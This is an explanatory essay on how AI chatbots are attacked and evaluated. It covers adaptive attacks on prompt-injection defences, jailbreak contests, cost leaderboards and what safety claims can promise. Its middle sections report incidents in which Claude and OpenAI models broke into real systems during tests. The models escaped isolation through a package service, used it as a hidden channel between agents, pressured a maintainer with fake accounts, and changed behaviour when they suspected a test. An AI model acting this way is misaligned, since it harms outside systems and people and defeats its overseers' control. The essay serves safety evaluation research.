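An adversary who wants a chatbot to fail won't draw prompts from the testers' distribution, so researchers also test models by attacking them. A successful attack proves that a failing input exists and that somebody with the attackers' budget could find it. An unsuccessful attack shows only that those attackers failed with the methods and money they had. No theorem like the one about SAT guarantees that testers will find a chatbot's failures.

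Most of these attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model do something its developer has forbidden, such as explain how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. A model can fail this way even if all its users are honest and make ordinary requests.

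### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Inventors of a defence often test it on a fixed list of known attacks. An attack success rate near zero on that list is an average-case guarantee for similar attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defence being tested. The inventors of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

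Nasr and colleagues used three automated attack methods, each of which tries a prompt, measures how well it worked and uses the result to choose the next one. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to succeed.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
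| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text with a second model | Above 90% |
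| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text with a second model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a hidden request and compares | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The success rates aren't comparable across rows, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's own benchmark. The useful comparison is between fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defence. Meta SecAlign's developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on a benchmark for agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). The adaptive attack reached 96% in the same setting. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the benchmark's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time.

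Three of the defences train a model on examples of attacks and rely on it to generalise to new ones. Researchers had tried this with image classifiers years earlier, and it failed there too. Searching for new attacks during training did help, but only against the kinds of attack that the search covered.

MELON depends partly on attackers not knowing what its hidden request looks like. Anyone who reads the paper learns this, so it is a much weaker secret than a cryptographic key. The secrecy gave little protection anyway, because the attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence.

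These attackers had plenty of computing power, and against the filters they could see a confidence score that a company might not reveal, so one could object that they were unrealistically strong. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work at all, not how much computing power it takes to break them. They accept that a defence can rest on computational hardness, as digital signatures do, but they don't think a defence is computationally hard to break if a cluster of graphics processors can do it in 24 hours.

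The contest answers the objection better, because its participants got only limited feedback and still succeeded in every scenario. Nasr and colleagues compared the participants with the automated search on a subset of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them and the participants, taken together, in 100%. Because the participants' figure pools the attempts of hundreds of people, it doesn't show that a typical person would outperform the search, but a deployed chatbot also faces hundreds of people.

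The filters may still be worth having, since they are easy to install and stop some careless attackers. The results don't show that every possible defence fails. Nasr and colleagues say that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that it is convincing only if the evaluators try hard to break the defence.

### A failure in every system

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest in which people attacked AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. Automated judges decided whether each attempt had worked, and participants could appeal to human experts.

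The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which some 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Yet every model broke its rules repeatedly, and for every type of forbidden behaviour in the contest. A developer could have accurately described the same data as "96.6% of attacks blocked" or as "no model was safe".

The contest mainly measured successes per session, not per attempt. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and attacks hidden in outside data in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where direct attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and hidden ones 36.8%. These rates are bad for anyone who plans to let an agent read their email, because strangers control much of what the agent reads while carrying out the user's request.

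Gray Swan's researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. The models failed on 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours when given a single attack for each, and most failed on nearly all the behaviours when given ten. Chance alone could produce a rise this steep. If each attack independently had a 20% chance of working, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time.

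These rates describe an attacker who starts with a collection of attacks that have already worked on some model, which in complexity theory would be called advice. Attacks that broke the more robust models tended to break the weaker ones too, so a collection built against one company's model is useful against another's. OpenAI's o3 joined the contest late, which may have inflated its failure rate, presumably because participants had already refined their attacks on other models.

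The models are now old, but the finding that robustness had little to do with general ability doesn't depend on their age. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it wasn't correspondingly harder to break. Letting a model reason for longer helped slightly in one case and hardly at all in another. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be safer against attack.

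### What a rate per attempt means after 100 attempts

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists how often attacks succeed against models released in November 2026. When the tests request help with chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeds 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates are 2.9% and 6.2%. In a public contest later that month, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models.

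Those figures are for one attempt, but attackers usually make more than one. The first column of numbers in the table gives the measured rates, and the other columns show what those rates would imply for repeated attempts if each attempt were independent and had the same chance of success.

| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts, calculated | 100 attempts, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, November contest | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
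| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47% | 99.8% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, November contest | 11.4% | 70% | Over 99.9% |

The calculated rates would be too high if the 1.4% comes from a few requests that the model answers easily while it always refuses the others. An attacker who wants one of the others would then never succeed, however many times they tried. The rates would be too low for an attacker who learns from each refusal. The forecasts of rare behaviours described earlier have a similar problem when they extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment.

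Even so, the table shows that an attacker who makes 100 attempts will probably fail if the success rate per attempt is 0.3%, but will almost certainly succeed if it is 3%. A provider who notices the failed attempts and closes the account after ten lowers the attacker's odds more than a moderate improvement in the model would, at least until the attacker opens another account.

Developers also report unsuccessful searches for attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, and its *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 reports the same. Such a result is more reassuring the more thorough the search was. It also covers only the most severe category, so the models could still have many less severe failures.

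A system can reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything, just as an errorless algorithm can avoid mistakes by answering "I don't know". Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's filters block some harmless uses, because it chose a wider safety margin while it improves the filters. To account for this trade-off, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures both how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, including under common attacks, and how often it answers harmless ones.

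### The cost of a reliable jailbreak

An attacker planning a weapon needs answers to many questions, so a prompt that works once is of limited use. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI published a ranking of models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on most harmful requests in a field. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets out the ranking's rules.

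They combined 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The test had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so an attack had to qualify in stages:

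1. It had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a field.
2. It then had to work on at least half of 24 new requests.
3. Finally, it had to work on at least 75% of all 72.

An attack that passed the last stage in any field counted as a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues ran the tests in the weeks beginning June 29 and July 13.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
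|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,200 |

The averages for Grok and Gemini are the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which implies that the random search cost about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the price of a Grok jailbreak for cyberattacks even lower, at $24. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who wants only one jailbreak, has to confirm that it is reliable and gains nothing from near-duplicates. On that basis, Grok's price for cyberattacks is $206. The models rank the same either way.

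The $14,200 figure is an estimate based on the 3/n rule, not the cost of an attack that worked. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind do, so someone choosing at random would have to test more than 333 of them on average to find one that works. Timm and colleagues convert this into dollars, and give the same $14,200 for Grok and Gemini in biology, where they also found no universal jailbreak. The figure depends more on how many attacks were tested than on how well any particular model resists them, and a lucky attacker could still succeed on the first try.

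It also applies only to random choice from this particular pool. For Grok, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's, a 12-fold increase. For Gemini, the increase was 26-fold. The expert used the same techniques as the program but combined them better. This is an example of the c-fold rule, but nobody could have known c in advance.

### What it means that two models held

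Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held" in the sense that none of the 1,500 attacks passed the final stage in any field. An attack that worked on 50 of the 72 requests would not have counted, though it would still have been useful to an attacker.

Grading errors make a 75% score even harder to reach. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 answers by hand and found that their automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. If these error rates held for every attack, an attack that works 75% of the time would score only about 58%, and an attack would have to work about 98% of the time to score 75%. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed jailbreaks, but they found no sign that this affects the comparison between models.

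Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which is the most important limit of their study. Every attack was a fixed text, sometimes with fixed follow-up messages, and none changed in response to the model's answers. They explain that searching against a live model would have cost too much for so many attacks and requests, and that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the strongest models. Given what happened to the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, a good result against fixed attacks alone is weak evidence that a model would withstand a determined attacker.

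The result still counts as evidence because the test was not trivially easy to pass. The same attacks broke two of the four models hundreds of times. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also held up. Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on several layers of protection, including filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and recommend that other companies copy these publicly described methods. FAR.AI itself calls the ranking a floor and not a certificate of safety.

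A newer model may resist jailbreaks better in some fields but not others. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four fields.

The difficulty of an attack can also be measured by how long it takes. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reported that attackers had broken every system tested, but that the time they needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. Seven hours would deter a casual attacker but not someone who has been planning an attack for months, although it does give the provider more time to notice.

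### A perfect record on direct requests

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) first gave the model direct requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, and it refused all of them. They then made the same kinds of requests using three attacks.

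| Attack | Effort | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from social media | 15 minutes | 100% |
| New, using only text instructions | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| New, also using control over the start of the model's answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

A tester who sampled only direct requests would have seen no failures and concluded from the 3/n rule that the failure rate was low. For an attacker with 15 minutes, the rate was 100%. Both results are correct for the distributions of inputs they came from.

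The most successful attack also took the least effort. It was created for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and worked on the new one unchanged. Struppek and colleagues also found that the model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding under the attacks.

A company that runs its own model can block a leaked attack once it learns of it, but it can't change copies that people have already downloaded. If DeepSeek fixed the version it hosts and released a better one, downloaded copies of the old weights would still fail on the same input indefinitely. The developer of a model with public weights therefore has to find a jailbreak before release to fix it in every copy.

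### Rare failures without an attacker

Unusual conditions can also cause failures that no one intended. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), an article in Fortune, reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On November 11, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

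The two facts are compatible because the 82% is an average over all the miles the cars drove, and freeway closures make up very little of that distance. Suppose, for illustration, that the cars met one closure per million miles. The record would then include about 270 closures. If the cars had handled them all perfectly, the 3/n rule would show only that they fail at fewer than about 1.1% of closures. Miles without closures would not improve this estimate.

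The two facts also concern different failures. The 82% figure covers injury crashes, so it is unaffected when a car drives into a closed road without hitting anyone. It would be the same even if the cars had made that mistake many times before June. To judge whether the cars obey road closures, we would need to count how often they drive into closed roads.

Cars that run the same software can also all make the same mistake. A road closure that confuses one human driver usually does not confuse the next, but several cars from the same fleet can drive into it one after another. Because these failures are not independent, they can occur in clusters, which an average failure rate does not show.

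The safety record is still impressive. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human driver for an ordinary city trip should care about the average, which strongly favours the Waymo. California also has to consider unusual days, and it restricted the cars where they had gone wrong but left them on city streets. That seems like a sensible way to use evidence about both average safety and unusual failures.

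### Tests that reached real systems

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explains that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

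The task was to break into a simulated system, so a model that did this would have passed the test. The same actions were a failure because the system was in fact real. The failure set therefore depends on facts outside the prompt, so testers can't list its members from prompts alone.

Anthropic put only part of the blame on the configuration. It also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Afterwards, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The system card for Fable 5.1 attributes this to increased uncertainty after the disclosures.

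The four incidents disprove any claim that the models never attack real systems while believing, or half believing, that they are in a simulation. They don't give a failure rate, since nobody has said how many comparable tests ran without trouble. But they came up during ordinary testing, without anyone searching for them, which suggests that such failures were not extremely rare under those conditions.

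The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. During a test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had turned on internet access and turned off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, so the incident doesn't show what the public version would have done. The institute says no harm resulted.

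In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute then replayed the scenario under changed conditions. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks, which suggests that the model had not attacked only because it thought nobody would be affected. Yet when the institute asked it separately about such an attack, the model often answered that the attack would be harmful.

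A questionnaire would therefore have been misleading. Asking a model whether an action is harmful is a different input from putting it in a position to take that action, and a low failure rate on the first doesn't guarantee a low rate on the second. The replay is more informative because it keeps the situation nearly the same and changes one fact at a time. However, the model may not treat the changed fact as true. A model that treats the situation as a possible test has reason to discount a statement that the victim is real.

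### Models that recognise a test

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether they had become safer or behaved better because they thought they were being tested.

The problem appears to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with access to the model's internal activations reviewed transcripts of automated safety audits, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced something it did.

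| Model | Audit transcripts scored 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Suppose testers ran n audits of Mythos 5.2 without seeing a serious failure, then discarded the 43% that the judge flagged for test awareness. The upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 3/n to about 5.3/n, and running fewer than twice as many audits would bring it back down to its original value. But this works only if the judge catches every case of test awareness and the remaining audits resemble real use. More audits won't help if the model behaves worse whenever it believes its actions have real consequences and the audits rarely convince it that they do.

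Test awareness could also make a model look worse than it is, for instance if it takes a harmful action because it assumes nothing is at stake. This is one possible explanation for the incidents in which Claude broke into real systems. cheema complains that Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect, so outsiders can't tell how to adjust the audit results.

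## What a safety claim about a deployed system can promise

Testers can't find every failure of a chatbot, so its developer has to decide how much assurance to require before releasing it. Some people think a low failure rate in ordinary use is enough, as long as nobody is likely to go looking for failures. Others want powerful systems to be safe on every input. A compromise, borrowed from cryptography, is to require safety against attackers with limited resources.

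### When a low failure rate is enough

Most people aren't trying to make the products they use fail. Someone who wants a chatbot to shorten a letter has no reason to spend a week looking for the one wording that makes it write something offensive. If a failing input is hard to find and nobody has a motive to look for it, it will hardly ever come up. We accept this kind of assurance in other areas. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) estimates that commercial aviation is about 99.9999% safe, and passengers board without proof that the aircraft is safe in all conditions. A developer who guards a chatbot against every conceivable misuse will also usually block more harmless requests.

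This argument depends on how much work a search takes, and AI is reducing that work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Those flaws are in ordinary software, but attackers can also automate the search for prompts that make a model fail, as Nasr and colleagues did.

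Suppose one in 10,000 prompts of a certain kind makes a chatbot fail. A person who writes and tests 50 prompts an hour needs 200 hours on average to find such a prompt. If a program can generate and test prompts for one cent each, finding one costs $100 on average. The failure rate is the same in both cases, but far more people can afford the second search. Whoever finds the prompt can also publish it, so others can use it without searching.

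Defenders can automate their searches too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI may give defenders a temporary advantage. If the developer in the example finds and blocks 99% of the failing prompts before release, the cost of the attacker's search rises from $100 to $10,000. That is an improvement, but it doesn't help against someone willing to spend that much.

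Average-case assurance therefore suits systems whose inputs outsiders can't choose, such as a program that sorts a company's own invoices, and systems whose mistakes are easy to correct. It is not enough for a public chatbot that could help somebody build a weapon, even if only one user in ten million would try.

### The case for safety on every input

A company can apologise for an offensive letter, but some failures are irreversible. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second, with a failure rate of one in a billion, would fail about once every 11.6 days. Even that low rate would be unacceptable if a single failure could kill many people.

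The system might also look for gaps itself. Yao argues that capable systems whose goals conflict with ours will seek out edge cases, "effectively turning every deployment into a worst-case scenario". If so, it matters little that a gap would rarely come up by chance.

Two incidents at OpenAI support part of this argument. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says nobody told them to target Hugging Face. The models had reached the internet through an internal service for software packages, which they had also used as a message board between agents that should have been separate, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. On September 20, another agent exploited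 a mistake in the network's address settings to send questions to an outside chatbot.

Testers who sampled ordinary tasks would probably never have found either route. The incidents don't show that the models were trying to do harm, but an agent that will try anything to finish its task can find the same gaps as a malicious one.

A realistic safety standard for a chatbot allows it to be wrong or confused on unfamiliar inputs, but requires that it never competently pursue a harmful goal. Far fewer inputs count as failures under this standard than under one that forbids all mistakes, which nobody can expect a chatbot to meet. Developers might be able to train a system so that it is easy to verify that it meets the narrower standard, though nobody has done so for a large language model.

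Yao thinks worst-case guarantees are necessary but machine learning can't provide them. In one argument, Yao starts with a logical formula and constructs a system that is safe exactly when the formula is true for every setting of its variables. A method that could efficiently verify every system could therefore efficiently decide whether any such formula is always true, which is impossible unless P = NP. This shows that some systems are hard to verify, but a developer needs to verify only one, and can choose which one to build.

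Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, criticises a similar step in another impossibility proof. Iris van Rooij and colleagues had argued that learning human-like behaviour from data is computationally intractable. Their proof shows that no efficient method can learn from every samplable distribution, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard distributions. Guerzhoy points out that the same reasoning would show that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, or even to tell dark images from bright ones, although they can do both.

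The same objection applies to Yao's argument about verification, but the objection doesn't show that verifying a chatbot is easy. Guerzhoy notes that nobody has proved human behaviour learnable either. A developer can't use a failed impossibility proof as evidence of safety.

Yao also claims that verification stays hard if we tolerate a small failure rate. But the theorem covers only tolerances below the system's smallest possible nonzero failure rate, which means tolerating no failures. If inputs are 100 bits long and equally likely, that smallest rate is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. The paper's target for high-stakes systems is much higher, at 10⁻⁹. Testers could establish that the average failure rate meets this target by sampling about three billion inputs and finding no failures, which is a lot of testing but not computationally intractable.

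Another of the paper's theorems is that safe systems have measure zero, so a randomly chosen system would have no chance of being safe. Yet in the paper's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random systems (0.372%) met the chosen safety threshold of 1%.

These problems don't weaken the argument that irreversible harm calls for more than a good average, and worst-case guarantees may still be possible for something simpler than the model. For example, 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access. Verifying that a computer has no internet connection is much easier than verifying that a model would never misuse one. Even so, a single faulty setting caused the September incident, and OpenAI responded by adding blocks at two independent layers.

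### Setting a budget for the attacker

Cryptographers promise only that no attacker with a realistic amount of computation will read an encrypted message. An attacker who tried all 2¹²⁸ keys of a common type of cipher would find the right one, but at a billion billion keys per second this would take about 11 trillion years. A developer could make a similar promise about a chatbot by stating how much money, time and information an attacker may have.

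This promise is stronger than one about ordinary users, because it covers people trying to cause a failure. It is also easier to support than a promise about every input. Customers can compare the stated budget with what a real attacker would gain from a failure.

Chatbots have a far smaller safety margin than a good cipher. Suppose attacks become half as expensive every six months. After two years, trying every key would still cost as much as about 700 billion years of computing costs today, while a chatbot that costs $10,000 to break today would cost $625. Cryptographers can also restore their margin by making the key four bits longer, but nobody knows a comparable adjustment for a chatbot. A claim that a chatbot resists attacks up to a given budget therefore needs an expiry date, and the developer has to repeat the tests when better attacks appear.

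Someone also has to choose the budget, and a developer that wants to release a product has a reason to choose a low one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's own leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

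There is some logic to this, since Timm and colleagues warn that attackers can choose the weakest model, so extra protection on one model may achieve little. But a developer could then lower its standard even when attackers have not become weaker.

Outside assessors would have less reason to choose a convenient budget. OpenAI has supported two California bills that would help, one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. Assessors would still have to guess what attackers will be able to do next year.

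For a public chatbot that could cause serious but limited harm, a claim about a budgeted attacker still seems the most useful of these standards. It accounts for people who want the chatbot to fail, and testers can gather evidence for it. But if a single failure could be catastrophic, such a claim is not enough, because an attacker might exceed the budget next year.

### Five claims about one chatbot

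Imagine a chatbot that answers a million questions a day for a chain of pharmacies. It fails if it recommends more than the maximum safe dose of a medicine. Its developer could make any of five claims, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe on logged traffic | It fails on at most one in a million of October's questions | Three million random questions from the October logs without a failure | Ten failures in a new sample of the same size |
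| Safe under bounded reweighting | It will fail on at most one in 10,000 questions this winter | The October result, and good reason to think no question will become over 100 times as common | A higher failure rate this winter |
| Safe against a budgeted attacker | Nobody can find a prompt that usually makes it fail with $10,000 and a month of ordinary access | Adaptive attacks by many independent teams with at least that budget | One such prompt, found within the budget |
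| Safe or abstaining | It never recommends a dangerous dose, and it answers at least 98% of ordinary questions | A sound check on every answer, and a measured refusal rate | One dangerous answer, or too many refusals |
| Safe on every input | It gives a safe and useful answer to every question | A proof for all questions, or a test of each one | One dangerous or useless answer |

The claim that a chatbot is safe on logged traffic would still be true if a journalist published a prompt that made it recommend a fatal dose every time. Ten failures in a new sample would refute the claim for practical purposes, because a chatbot that met the claimed failure limit would fail that often in only about one in 900 such samples.

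**Safe under bounded reweighting.** This claim applies the c-fold rule with c = 100. If flu makes questions about fever medicine 30 times as common, the limit still holds. But the rule no longer helps if a new medicine goes on sale in November, because questions about it had almost no probability in October. The developer can watch for new topics but can't check the limit for each exact question, because customers rarely use the same wording twice. The claim therefore rests partly on a judgement about which questions are alike.

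A developer might claim that a system is safe against attackers with a limited budget. Suppose 60 independent teams each spend $10,000 trying to break it and all fail. By the 3/n rule, the developer can be 95% confident that a similar team would succeed less than 5% of the time. That evidence costs $600,000, and it is still only an average-case guarantee, because the teams are a sample of possible attackers. It doesn't prove that nobody can succeed, and it may not hold for better attackers. Attackers can also copy working prompts from a website for free, so the developer has to look for leaked prompts and block them.

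**Safe or abstaining.** Few tasks have a sound checker, but the developer could restrict what the chatbot can say. For instance, the model might be limited to choosing one of 5,000 answers written by pharmacists or referring the customer to a person. If ordinary software enforces this limit, no prompt can produce any other text. A customer could still receive the wrong answer from the list, such as an adult dose for a child. To rule that out, the software would need the patient's age, and the guarantee would hold only if the customer entered it correctly. An attacker could also make the chatbot refer a customer to a person instead of answering, which might matter if the question is urgent.

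A system can't meet a claim that it is safe on every input by refusing to answer, so the developer would need an exact definition of a useful answer to any question anyone could type. That is unrealistic for a chatbot but realistic for a dose calculator. With 500 medicines, 100 ages and 200 body weights, there are 10 million possible inputs, and a computer can check every result against an approved table. A pharmacy could leave doses to the calculator and make a weaker claim about its chatbot's other answers.

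### What developers and evaluators promise now

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published with their ranking of models, comes closest to the claim about a budgeted attacker. The standard covers common jailbreak techniques and requires reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that "no known or readily discoverable instance of these jailbreaks can reliably elicit operational compliance" with requests about weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. "Known" covers prompts that attackers can copy, and "readily discoverable" covers new ones that they could find on a low budget.

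"Reliably" is vague, but the tests behind the ranking suggest a threshold, because a universal jailbreak has to work on more than 75% of the requests in a field. Timm and colleagues have left adaptive attacks for later versions, so the standard is currently weaker than the pharmacy's claim, which covers any attack that $10,000 can buy.

The techniques in the tests combine into more than 100 million different attacks. Even if 1,000 attacks drawn uniformly at random from these all fail, up to about 300,000 could still work under the 3/n rule. Failing the standard is much clearer evidence than meeting it, since one easy and reliable jailbreak is enough to show that the safeguards are inadequate.

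OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says the company's aim for public releases is to "protect against misuse and misalignment at scale". Misuse implies an adversary, so this too is closest to the claim about a budgeted attacker, but the phrase gives no budget or acceptable success rate. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI tests its most advanced models with automated attacks before release and brings in outside testers for the most capable ones. OpenAI may withhold a model if the evidence falls short. These tests provide the right kind of evidence for a budgeted claim, but outsiders would need to know what budget the attackers used and how often they succeeded.

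OpenAI relies on four layers of protection: the model's own training, limits on what it can access, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. If each layer independently missed one attack in ten, one attack in 10,000 would get past all four. But if their failures overlap so that one attack in 100 gets past every layer, the combined failure rate is at least 100 times higher. An adversary will look for those attacks, so the developer has to test all the layers together.

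For models still in training, OpenAI doesn't yet think alignment alone can prevent harm, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. None of the five claims covers these measures, because they limit the damage after a failure instead of making failures rarer. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice the problem. In the September incident, monitoring took up to 15 minutes to detect the agent's behaviour, and the job ran for hours before anyone stopped it. An automatic stop would now remove most of that delay, but not the time needed for detection.

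OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would take the form of safety cases, which the paper defines as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". A safety case could support any of the five claims, so it matters which one the developer argues for. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

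OpenAI's rule for releasing models is also open to interpretation. The company promises not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". Its safety group assesses the risk that remains, so the rule doesn't promise safety on every input. Depending on what counts as sufficient, it could require a low failure rate on ordinary traffic or resistance to a well-funded attacker.

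The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes safeguards as measures "to prevent users eliciting harmful information or actions from models". Taken literally, this matches "safe or abstaining", because a model can prevent harm by refusing. But this defines the purpose of safeguards and does not guarantee that they always work.

Legal requirements add another kind of promise, a commitment to follow a process, which matches none of the five claims. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses and reduces serious risks under the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models. A developer can break such a commitment even if its model never fails. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued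 that OpenAI may have violated the California law by not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. Publication matters for the other claims too, because outsiders can't check unpublished evidence.

According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is "no agreed way to judge whether those safeguards are effective" or to compare them across models. Two developers can therefore both call their risks "sufficiently minimized" when one has tested its model against attackers with $1,000 and the other against attackers with $1 million. The research organisation GovAI published the technical report, which presents its authors' views rather than GovAI's.
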